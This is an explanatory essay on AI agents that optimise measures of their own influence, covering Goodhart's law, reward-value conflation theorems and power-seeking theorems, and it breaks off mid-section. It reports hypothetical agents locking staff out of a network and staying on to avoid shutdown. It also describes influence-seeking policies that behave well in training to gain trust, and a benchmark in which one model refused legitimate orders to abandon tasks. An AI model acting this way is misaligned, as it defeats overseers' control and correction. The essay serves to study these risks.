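# When an Agent Optimises a Measure of Its Own Influence or Control

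## Counts, influence and purpose, and how they come apart

People and organisations that want influence usually track it by counting something, such as a party's members, a company's accounts or a campaigner's followers. AI systems that act on their own can come to do the same, because they were told to or because training produced the habit. The count can then rise while the agent's ability to affect anything stays the same, or the agent can gain that ability but stop using it for the people who wanted it to have it. Economists, social scientists and AI safety researchers have each described parts of these problems, mostly under the name of Goodhart's law.

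### Agents, rewards and goals

An *agent*, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions to raise some quantity, whether a person, an organisation or an AI system. Most of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) sets it out as follows. At any moment the world is in one of a number of states. The agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of the agent picking each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state, and one policy is better than another if it earns a higher average reward over the long run.

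The true reward function expresses what people want. Designers can seldom write it down, so the agent optimises a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure.

People also have two kinds of goals: *terminal goals*, which they want for their own sake, and *instrumental goals*, which they want only as a means to something else. Marklund and colleagues imagine a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health, and an assistant cannot tell which from watching her choose. A proxy learned from such choices can therefore reward an instrumental goal as if it were terminal.

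*Influence* here means the ability to change what happens or what others do, and *control* means influence that is close to complete. Ordinary usage is looser. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that on one natural reading, power is the ability to bring about the outcomes you desire, which is narrower than influence. An official who can block every project in a ministry but start none has a great deal of influence, but perhaps little power in this narrower sense. It helps to leave desires out of the definition of influence and treat them separately as the *purpose*, meaning what whoever set the agent its task wanted the influence for.

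### The chain and its two gaps

A company might put an AI agent in charge of maintaining its computers. The managers want the agent to have enough control over the network to keep it running for the staff, but they score it on the number of systems it administers. The agent has a budget of 100 units. Enrolling a server uses 10 units, and each server carries 5% of the company's traffic. Enrolling an idle test account, which carries no traffic, uses 0.1 units. An agent that maximises its score enrols 1,000 test accounts, which gives it a score of 1,000 but no control over traffic. If it enrolled ten servers instead, it would score only 10 but control half the traffic.

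The mixtures lie on a straight line between those two. If the agent spends the whole budget and enrols *n* servers, its count is 1,000 − 99*n* and its share of the traffic is 5*n*%, so each server lowers the count by 99. The budget allows at most ten servers, so any count above ten must include test accounts. Among agents that spend everything, the one with the highest count has the least influence.

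Now suppose the managers notice and score the agent on its share of the traffic instead. It enrols ten servers, then changes the passwords and turns away the staff who need the machines, perhaps because anyone who can log in can also take a server off its list. The agent now has real influence, because it can slow, reroute or cut off half of the company's traffic. But the company is worse off than it was with the useless accounts, which nobody needed. The new score measures influence better, but the agent's influence still doesn't serve the company's purpose.

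One might still think that more resources can do no harm, and there is a theorem close to that thought. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI might bring about catastrophe, gives it with its conditions. Let Π₁ be the set of policies open to an agent and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of Π₁. Write V(π) for the expected value of following policy π. If the old options remain available, at the same value and no extra cost, then

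sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁,

which is to say that the best expected value within the agent's reach cannot fall. The conditions carry most of the weight. Free test accounts could not hurt the agent's chances of controlling traffic. At 0.1 each, out of a fixed budget, they crowd out the servers. Real acquisition also takes time and can provoke other people to respond, and the same analysis insists on counting those effects. Besides, V is the value by the agent's own objective. The theorem is silent about the staff who cannot log in.

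### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point, arguably earlier, about social statistics: the more officials rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more it is subject to corruption and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor. People now use the idea more broadly than either man did, to mean that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure.

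An agent can exploit a flawed proxy without any bad intent. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that an agent which neutrally maximises a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy exceeds the true value, because very high scores are unusually likely to lie there. The maintenance agent chooses idle accounts only because they are the cheapest way to raise its score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) says that optimisation will accept an arbitrarily large loss in a feature the proxy omits for an arbitrarily small gain in the score. In the company's case, the omitted feature is traffic. If the price of a test account rose from 0.1 to 9.05, only a little below that of a server, eleven accounts would still score one point more than ten servers, and the agent would give up half the company's traffic for that point.

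*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Whoever chooses the measure, called the regulator, has a true goal G but can act only on a metric M, for instance by accepting only states where M passes some threshold. Here the managers are the regulator, the count is M, and the agent's influence over traffic is G.

The *regressional* mechanism can arise from random error alone. If M equals G plus a random error, then selecting for high M also selects for high error. For example, setting the test accounts aside, the managers might try out many versions of the agent. The number of servers a version actually runs varies around 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the company's register miscounts with an independent error of the same size, both roughly normal. A version recorded in the register as running 9 servers will actually run 7.5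 on average.

This is disappointing rather than disastrous, since the managers still do best by keeping the version with the highest count. Arbital, crediting Garrabrant, says the same of any two positively correlated quantities with a joint normal distribution. But the result depends on how the errors are distributed. Arbital also describes ten actions, five of them worth $10 each with a noise of $2 in the estimates, and five worth −$20 each with a noise of $100. Picking the highest estimate selects one of the bad five about nine times in ten. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives a general condition for avoiding the worst outcome: the error must have a thinner tail than the goal, so that huge errors are rarer than huge true values. It doubts that anyone can verify this for general-purpose AI. The maintenance agent clearly fails the condition once test accounts are back on sale, since its influence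 stops at half the traffic while its count can reach 1,000.

*Extremal* failures come from pushing M outside its observed range. Suppose that the managers chose their score after watching human administrators, who ran between two and eight systems each, all of them servers. They correctly found that each system carried 5% of traffic. The rule cannot hold beyond twenty systems, because twenty servers would carry all the traffic, and at 1,000 systems it would predict fifty times the company's total. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a rule that was too simple from the start from a rule that was correct within its range but fails beyond it, where a different regime applies. The company has the second problem, because entries on the register were servers at low counts but are accounts at high counts.

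In the *causal* mechanism, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between M and G. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who sites windmills using a model of wind speed and builds so many that the wind drops. Similarly, the managers could assign the agent more and more servers until the engineers, uneasy at how much depends on one program, route traffic around them and each server carries less than 5%. More crudely, the managers could add entries to the register in the agent's name. That sets M directly and leaves G unchanged, like a teacher raising her pupils' marks by rewriting them. Even a small intervention of this kind breaks the link, whereas an extremal failure occurs only at large values.

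The *adversarial* mechanism involves other parties with their own aims. For example, department heads who want to get rid of obsolete machines, and who know that a long list pleases the managers, can sign those machines over to the agent. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this pattern with Campbell's law. They treat incentives separately as the cobra effect, named after a perhaps apocryphal story of colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A maintenance agent that creates new test accounts just to enrol them is an example of the cobra effect.

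The categories overlap. The same 1,000 accounts illustrate an extremal failure if they already existed and a cobra effect if the agent created them, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional case does not feel like what the original law was about. Both objections have some merit. The adversarial category includes both dead machines from other departments and new accounts created by the agent, which call for different remedies. In the regressional case, the relation between M and G stays the same rather than collapsing, and only the selection is unlucky.

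In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes sorting the failures by the mistake behind them instead. The mistake can be about which things cause which, the form of the dependence, or the distribution of the random part. On this account, every Goodhart problem is a misunderstanding of how interventions, targets and measurements are related. This fits the managers well but the agent badly, since an agent that maximises the count as instructed has misunderstood nothing.

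All four mechanisms also apply between influence and purpose, with influence as M and purpose as G. A modest amount of control over the servers may go with good service, because staff can still complain and managers can still overrule the agent. That is weak evidence about how an agent would behave if nobody could overrule it. This is an extremal failure that a better count of influence would not reveal.

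### Targets, penalties and indicators

So far the measure has been a target for the agent to raise, but the influence it measures need not be the agent's own. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI raise a measure of people's power. It notes that an older measure, empowerment (how far an agent's actions determine its future situation, in bits), is hard to compute, so other researchers instead used the variance of the end states that random actions reach. That variance is a proxy for empowerment, which is itself a proxy for influence.

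A designer can also use a measure of influence as a penalty, subtracting it from the agent's reward. One such penalty tracks changes in attainable utility, meaning how much of a given reward the agent could obtain from its current state. A penalty gives the agent an incentive to gain influence that the measure misses, rather than to inflate the measure as it would if the measure were a target. For example, if the managers reward the maintenance agent for every repair and deduct a point for every system it enrols, the best single system to enrol is the login server through which the staff reach everything else. Enrolling it loses the agent one point but gives it control over the whole network.

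The third use is as an *indicator*, which outside observers read and the agent is not told to change. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, built one for a situation close to the one in the example. They put seven language models in charge of a sandboxed Linux machine, gave them 2,800 maintenance tasks in total, and looked for anything the models took or did beyond what the task required, such as giving themselves standing administrator rights while setting up an account for somebody else. One of the seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged all the records. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them. Corrected rates per model ranged from zero to 5.56%.

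Those rates are low, and the judge could recognise power-seeking, since it flagged every run in which the researchers had told a model outright to seek power. But the rates still depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, tended to start later tasks in the queue without instructions, and Azarm and colleagues attribute much of that to hallucination. The main score also leaves out refusals of a legitimate order to abandon a task, which they scored separately even though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70% of such orders, saying they looked like an attempt to trick it. It is hard to tell from the record whether this was a bid for control or misplaced caution, but including these refusals in the main score would have changed the results. The human reviewers also checked only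 a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless, and assumed that the rest were harmless too.

An indicator escapes Goodhart's law only while no one optimises or selects for it. Once a developer trains models to score low on such a test, or keeps only the models that do, the test works as a penalty and Goodhart's law applies to it.

### Assigned and acquired targets

In the example, the managers wrote the count into the agent's score, but an agent can also come to pursue the count without anyone assigning it. Mateusz distinguishes the two cases using standard AI alignment terms. The first is a failure of *outer alignment*, in which designers give the AI an objective that does not fully specify what they want. The second is a failure of *inner alignment*, in which the AI develops an internal objective during training that differs from the one they specified.

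The managers might reward only completed repairs and never mention the number of systems administered. During training, versions of the agent that enrol more systems would still complete more repairs, because they can reach more of the faults. Training strengthens whatever behaviour accompanied success, including enrolment. The resulting agent may enrol systems only when a repair calls for it, or it may enrol them regardless. These two agents behave alike as long as every enrolment helps with some repair.

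An assigned count is much easier to correct than an acquired one, because managers can read it in the scoring rule and replace it. They have to infer an acquired count from the agent's behaviour, by putting the agent where further systems would no longer help with any repair and watching whether it keeps enrolling them. The SysAdmin tasks come close to this test, since each can be fully completed without the extra access. But Azarm and colleagues chose tasks in which the extra access would still look useful, so an agent that takes it may only be trying to complete the repair.

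## The view that rewarding influence turns a means into an end

People usually give an agent influence so that it can achieve something else, such as keeping a network running. On one view, rewarding the influence itself defeats that purpose, because an agent that earns points for holding influence, or that did well in training because it held some, will end up pursuing influence whether or not anything comes of it. There is an informal argument for this view, about the kinds of agent that training tends to produce, and a mathematical one, about how small an error in the reward can be and still ruin the result.

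### What training selects

The informal case comes mostly from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control of AI without a single malicious system taking them by surprise.

The first starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner can test many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but nobody can test ways of helping him find out whether he should, because no quick measurement gives the answer. Christiano also contrasts wealth on paper with effective control over resources, which is the same gap as the one between count and influence. He expects machine learning to widen such gaps, because it lets people search through far more strategies. In one of his examples, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits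 to affect the world, but their advisers just manipulate them into thinking that they have had an impact. People can repair bad measures for a while. Eventually, he argues, the system becomes too complex for people to repair by reasoning, and the repairs themselves come to depend on trial and error against some easy measure.

The second can happen even when the measure is good. Training tries many policies and keeps those that score well. Suppose one of them seeks influence for its own sake and models the world well enough to predict that high scorers get deployed and trusted. It will do the assigned task well because that is a good way to gain influence, and its score will not distinguish it from a policy that simply aims at the task.

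Christiano says he does not know how often training would find such policies. Many goals would lead a policy to seek influence, while the intended goal is one narrow target, so influence-seekers may be more common among the possible policies. On the other hand, training modifies successful policies gradually, so a policy might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But he doubts that this reassurance lasts. While such a sophisticated policy's conception of the goal is still imperfect, making the policy seek influence slightly more could raise its score as much as improving that conception. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

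These claims are judgements rather than measurements. Counting goals is weak evidence unless training samples them fairly evenly, and the gradual changes Christiano describes are a reason to think it doesn't. His argument about persistence seems stronger to me than his argument about frequency, or at least it needs fewer assumptions. If overseers give more influence to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. Overseers can weed out influence-seekers only while they understand more than the influence-seekers do.

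Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, raises a similar worry with a different argument. He distinguishes problems with proxies, such as a system that raises its human ratings by hiding what it does, from problems with search, which are close to the inner alignment failures described earlier. A search problem can arise even if the ratings capture exactly what people want. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans want sex and status and use birth control. Carlsmith also gives a second-hand account of an experiment in which the computer scientists Ackley and Littman evolved simulated creatures that could hide from predators in trees. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

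Influence could be a proxy goal, like the trees. Carlsmith gives two reasons why agents may learn a proxy goal more easily than the real one: it may be simpler, and it may give faster feedback. Access to a server has both advantages over serving the staff well, which is hard to define and may take months to show. He mentions in a footnote that an agent might value power for its own sake because power was correlated with good performance in training. But he sets that case aside, and most of his report is about power as a means to other ends.

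In Carlsmith's route, the agent learns to want influence because influence helped it score, and it would probably seek influence openly during training. In Christiano's, the agent scores well in order to gain influence, and it is much harder to catch because it would avoid seeking influence openly for as long as that helped it. Carlsmith calls the frequency of search problems an open empirical question, and allows that the best performers may be agents that care about the intended criteria for their own sake. Developers might also expose bad objectives by searching for inputs that reveal them, or by reading them from a system's internal states.

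### A three-state example

Neither Christiano nor Carlsmith estimates how wrong a reward has to be before it does serious harm. Marklund and colleagues calculate this for a small artificial environment and find that a very slight error can be enough.

The environment has three states, with these true rewards:

| State | True reward per step | What happens if the agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | It reaches the instrumental state with probability ε, and otherwise remains |
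| Instrumental | −1 | It reaches the terminal state |
| Terminal | M, a large number | It returns to the common state |

In the first two states the agent can also choose to stay. From the terminal state it always goes back to the common one.

With M = 100 and ε = 1%, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. Each cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the most any policy can earn. The worst policy moves to the instrumental state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

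Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental state, where it gives 5 instead of −1. By the proxy, cycling yields 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step, while staying in the instrumental state yields 5 a step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there permanently, which is the worst available policy by the true reward.

A payment of 5 is far more than it takes. Let *x* be the proxy's payment at the instrumental state. Staying earns *x* a step and cycling earns (*x* + 100)/102, so staying wins when

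102*x* > *x* + 100, or *x* > 100/101 ≈ 0.99.

The tipping point is about 1% of M. The correct payment is −1, so on a scale that runs to 100, an error of just under two points is enough to turn the best policy into the worst.

This happens because the agent can collect the instrumental reward far more often than the terminal one. Under any policy, it can spend at most about 1% of its steps in the terminal state, but it can spend nearly all of them in the instrumental state. In general, the tipping point is εM/(1 + ε), so it falls as the terminal state becomes harder to reach. If the agent left the common state with probability 10% instead of 1%, the tipping point would be about 9.1, and an instrumental reward of 5 would do no harm.

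Marklund and colleagues do not apply this example to influence, but the instrumental state can stand for holding access or support. Suppose the company from the earlier example gives its agent control of the whole network only for major upgrades. On any ordinary day, the agent has a 1% chance of getting control. Each day it holds control is worth −1 to the company, because the staff cannot work. The next day it can carry out the upgrade, which is worth 100, and control then returns to the staff. The managers have noticed that control comes before every upgrade, so they give the agent 5 points for each day it holds control. The agent really does control the network, but it never upgrades anything because that would end its control, so the staff stay locked out.

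This version of the failure depends on the agent losing its influence by using it. If the agent kept control after an upgrade and could carry out another every second day, it would average 52.5 points a day by upgrading and 5 by doing nothing. The example fits a politician who loses support by passing an unpopular reform better than it fits ordinary administrator rights, which an administrator keeps after making a repair.

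### Conflation of reward and value

The payment of 5 was arbitrary, but Marklund and colleagues argue that errors in this direction are likely, because people and algorithms tend to confuse a state's reward with its *value*. The reward is what the agent earns in that state, while the value, V\*, is how much more than the long-run average the agent goes on to earn if it starts there and follows the best policy.

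With the same numbers, an agent that starts in the instrumental state earns 99 over two steps and is then back in the common state, whose value is set to 0. Subtracting the long-run average for two steps, 1.94, gives the instrumental state a value of 97.06. The same calculation gives the terminal state a value of 99.03. The instrumental state has the lowest reward of the three states, but its value is close to the highest.

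A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with V\* if there are numbers c > 0, k, and β between 0 and 1, with β above 0, such that

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*.

The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy is the value function. The constants c and k are included because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the ranking of policies.

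In the example, a β slightly above 2% is enough to cause the failure. At 3%, the proxy reward is about 1.94 in the instrumental state and 99.97 in the terminal state. Staying in the instrumental state therefore averages about 1.94 a step, while cycling averages just under 1.

Theorem 1 generalises this to any minimum degree of conflation β, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough for that β, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1. The proof uses the conditions ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which are stricter than necessary. For β = 3%, they require M to exceed 10,000, although M = 100 is enough at ε = 1%.

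However, the theorem fixes the degree of conflation before the environment, so it does not show that every slight conflation is dangerous in a given environment. With M = 100 and ε = 1%, a β of 1% would be harmless. The risk therefore depends on how much conflation real rewards contain and how rare the real goal is.

### Where conflation comes from

Designers sometimes deliberately reward a means as if it were an end. An agent learns slowly if it receives a reward only at the end of a task, so designers also reward it for progress, a practice called reward shaping. This has often gone wrong. Marklund and colleagues cite a boat-racing program that drove in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the lap, and a simulated cyclist that circled its goal because it earned rewards for moving closer.

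Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how designers who shape rewards by hand can reward progress without changing which policies are better. In the simplest version, the designer rewards a change of state and deducts the same amount when the agent reverses it. The managers could give the agent 5 points when it gains control of the network and deduct 5 when it gives control up. Holding control would then earn nothing extra, and upgrading would again be the best policy. This seriously qualifies the view that rewarding influence must turn it into an end.

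But designers now often learn rewards from people's choices instead of writing them down, and here conflation can enter without anyone intending it. In a standard method, people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. The method then looks for a reward function that would explain their choices, on the assumption that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider where each clip leaves the agent, as someone buying a car thinks about how well it will age. On their model, the probability that a person picks clip *h* over clip *h′* is

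σ(R(h) + V\*(end of h) − R(h′) − V\*(end of h′)),

where R is the reward collected before the final state and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

When two one-step clips start from the same state, the reward at the start is the same in both and cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The method wrongly treats that difference as a difference in reward. Theorem 2 shows that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states to one another, the learned reward equals the value function V\* plus a constant.

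In the upgrade example, the managers might compare a clip in which the agent gains control with one in which it keeps waiting. They sensibly prefer the first because an upgrade worth 100 is now one step away. The method then scores control 97 points above waiting, when the true difference is −1. The error comes from how the method converts their choices into rewards. Choosing more carefully would not help, because the managers are already right about what they want and how to get it. Theorem 3 confirms that a reward learned this way produces the worst policy in the three-state example, and at ε = 1% any M above about 1.01 is enough to cause this.

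These results assume one-step clips and people who judge value correctly. With longer clips, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues state that severe misalignment still follows, but they give no separate theorem for that case. The 2% threshold suggests that a mixture would offer little protection in an environment like theirs.

### How far the example reaches

Marklund and colleagues say that Theorem 1 covers only their three-state example. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V\*. They leave a general theorem to later work but name two properties that should make an environment vulnerable. First, some states have high reward but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, the agent can often visit other states that have high value but rewards well below average.

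Their examples of real agents stuck on a learned reward come from two video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there. The ladder leads to a key that the agent needs to finish the level, but finishing ends the game, so the agent would receive no further reward. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. This movement earned learned reward but no points in the game.

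The paper's other two cases are hypothetical and closer to influence. One is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from therapists' choices between transcripts would probably credit the short periods too. Since a cured patient no longer needs the therapist, the AI could get more reward by asking for short periods indefinitely and never curing anyone. The company selling it would presumably notice and fix this, but the AI might then settle on another intermediate step, which would also need fixing.

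In the second case, people want an agent to shut down, and the agent earns a proxy reward for each step towards shutting down. It stays on to keep collecting that reward, and so keeps control over its own operation, though nobody rewarded it for staying on. This differs from the usual argument, which is that an agent will resist shutdown because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off.

These cases make the mechanism easier to recognise but do little to establish how common it is. The games show that an agent can get stuck on an intermediate step when its reward was learned, but it would take experiments with trained agents to show that they get stuck on influence in particular. Researchers knew long before this work that rewarding subgoals can go wrong. Marklund and colleagues add a set of conditions under which even a slight reward for a subgoal is enough to cause the problem.

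### When people adopt the metric as a value

In the examples so far, the people know what they want throughout, and only the agent pursues something else. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a related failure in which people's own values change, and defines it by three conditions. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present an explicit and usually simplified expression of some value, often a number. That expression then comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their own circumstances. For instance, someone joins Twitter to connect with people and ends up caring more about followers.

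Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News & World Report*, which the sociologists Espeland and Sauder studied. Schools that once pursued different missions, such as serving their local community, mostly gave them up to protect their rank, because schools that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants. Nguyen allows that incentives may explain this, since administrators could have kept their values and still had no choice. He thinks the effect on students went deeper, because most of them seemed to care about the rankings directly and assumed that the highest-ranked school was the best one for them.

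Incentives explain another of his cases even less well. When the United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it, the committee warned loudly that it was a gross simplification. Governments still became intent on raising their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

A person can use a metric without being captured by it. Nguyen describes an activist for immigration reform who wants to attend a highly ranked law school because she will need the influence. She weighs the rankings against how well each school would teach her the work. She still decides by her richer values, so she can revise the proxy or drop it. What Nguyen calls *application capture* is harder to detect. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth but judge each of his papers by its citations. Managers can likewise keep saying that they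 want a reliable network while judging every decision by how many systems their agent controls. In the formal example, Marklund and colleagues hold the true reward fixed, so someone can always compare the agent's behaviour with it. Application capture would remove that safeguard, because managers whose own standard has shifted towards the proxy will see an agent with a high score and conclude that all is well.

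Accounts differ on what goes wrong in such cases. Nguyen thinks the harm is that people hand over the work of deciding what to value, and that this is a harm even if they agree to it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something is wrong but asks the narrower question of when maximising a proxy makes things worse. Someone who becomes healthier by chasing a step count has suffered no loss by Neth's test, but may have by Nguyen's. Neth's question is more pressing for an agent's managers because they can answer it without first deciding whether an AI system has values that a metric could capture.

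Neth uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a state of the world is a list of features, each of which uses up limited resources. The proxy counts only some of the features. Maximising it drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to an omitted feature could raise a counted one instead. The result holds even if people do not value the counted feature in itself, so it covers influence that they want only as a means.

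That alone does not show that things get worse. In Neth's example, people care equally about two features, *x* and *y*, and can reach any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither feature below zero. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising *x* alone leads to about 4.25 of *x* and no *y*. If people start with 3 of each, their total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if they start with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25.

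Neth therefore proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum now and every attainable state that puts it at its minimum is worse than the present one. Where this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Neth finds the condition plausible wherever the omitted features matter a good deal, but the result concerns only the long run and doesn't establish how soon the decline begins.

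The two models need different fixes. In Neth's model, the proxy omits a feature, so adding that feature would help if anyone could measure it. In the three-state example, the agent never goes to the terminal state even though the proxy omits nothing and gives the full reward of 100 for reaching it. Managers who responded to this failure by adding a reward for completed upgrades would be adding one that already exists.

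Neth thinks the most promising remedy is to stop optimising once things start to get worse, then build a better proxy and try again. This requires someone to notice the decline, which is difficult when the omitted features are hard to measure or the effects take time to appear. With an AI system, it also requires that people can switch the system off, which Neth does not assume. Influence is an awkward proxy here because an agent that has gained too much control over a network may be able to prevent anyone from stopping it, whereas a department that has published too many weak papers can simply stop.

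## The view that the danger is overstated

An agent that controls a network can stop people from correcting it, but sceptics doubt that it would want to. Some philosophers deny that power is useful to agents in general, at least in any sense that would make it dangerous. They direct most of their criticism at a set of theorems that seem to prove otherwise. A separate argument is that cheating on a measure is self-limiting, because an agent that can write its own score has no need to control anything else.

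### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best known of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked what an agent's best policy would look like to someone who knows how its environment works but not its reward function.

Suppose an agent must choose between a left branch that leads to a single end state, shutdown, and a right branch that leads to three end states it can choose among. The agent stays permanently in whichever end state it reaches, and it maximises only its long-run average reward. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is on the right with probability 3/4.

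The random draw isn't essential. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders, and 18 of these put the highest reward on the right. Turner and colleagues mean roughly this when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. If the options on one branch include a relabelled copy of those on the other, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first branch as favour the second. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as one state with no way out, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

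Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions. Let R(s) be the reward in state *s*. Let γ, the discount rate, be a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward once for every step it has to wait. Let W(s) be the largest discounted total that the agent can obtain from *s* onwards. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [W(s) − R(s)],

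where the average runs over some chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent cannot affect, and the factor in front turns a total into an amount per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that has just gone left has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that has just gone right has 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

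These figures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If it contains only one, which gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, then shutdown has the highest POWER of any state, as Turner and colleagues point out. The figures also depend on the agent's patience. An agent that values only its next step has no tendency to go right, because the two states just past the fork are equally likely to have the higher reward.

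### Thorstad's five objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts the mathematics but rejects its use as evidence that AI systems will disempower humanity. That conclusion requires what he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue something such as power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. This is much stronger than the claim that power would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

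He calls his first objection *premise shifting*. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe depends on agents taking power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but do not prove it. Under their definition, an agent that values shutdown most could even seek power by shutting itself down.

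Thorstad's *wise fool* objection is that the models describe an agent clever enough to overcome humanity as a simple reinforcement learner, with rewards attached directly to states. A more sophisticated agent might consider reasons for and against shutdown that such a model cannot represent. That is true, but an agent can understand a reason without acting on it, so better reasoning alone would not make it safe.

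The *amorality* objection is about whether the agent would act on such reasons. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these four acts would rank one of the bad ones highest, but nobody concludes that a reasonably decent person is likely to harm her. Existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so he thinks anyone who expects more advanced systems to lack moral understanding or motivation needs to argue for it. Reproducing the judgements is decent evidence of understanding but weaker evidence of motivation, which is what would hold an agent back.

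*Designer neutrality* is the assumption that nobody in particular chose the rewards. At the fork, six of the 24 orders favour shutdown, and a designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown needs only one of them. Thorstad makes the same objection to an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides resources among regions of the universe. The agent takes resources from a region whenever it values what it can gain elsewhere more than the most it could lose there. People in a region to which it gives little weight will lose their resources. But the designers presumably set the weights, and if they gave that region a high weight, the agent would move resources towards it. Choosing good rewards may be hard in practice, but Thorstad says that this claim also needs an argument. Marklund and colleagues supply part of one, since in their model people who choose sensibly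 can still teach an agent to value a means above its end.

Thorstad asks, under the heading *threat durability*, whether an easy fix would remove the danger. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep, for example. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. The same thing happens at the fork if the left branch has twelve harmless end states instead of one, because the best of the fifteen end states is then on the left with probability 80%.

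Someone who relies on the theorems has two options. They can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the harmless states are all much alike and treat them as it would treat shutdown, but then counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Or they can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would give designers a simple way to make agents harmless. I expect most people to choose the first option. That choice seriously weakens the theorems as predictions, because their results change with how finely the model divides a harmless outcome. But it is less reassuring about the agents themselves, since an agent that treats Dreamland like shutdown might avoid both.

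### Gallow's agent with random desires

The theorems are one attempt to make precise what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, tests the thesis with ordinary decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about, and models this ignorance by giving each possible outcome an independent random value, distributed symmetrically around the same average.

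Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. When she has more than two, she is more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds three biases in her choices.

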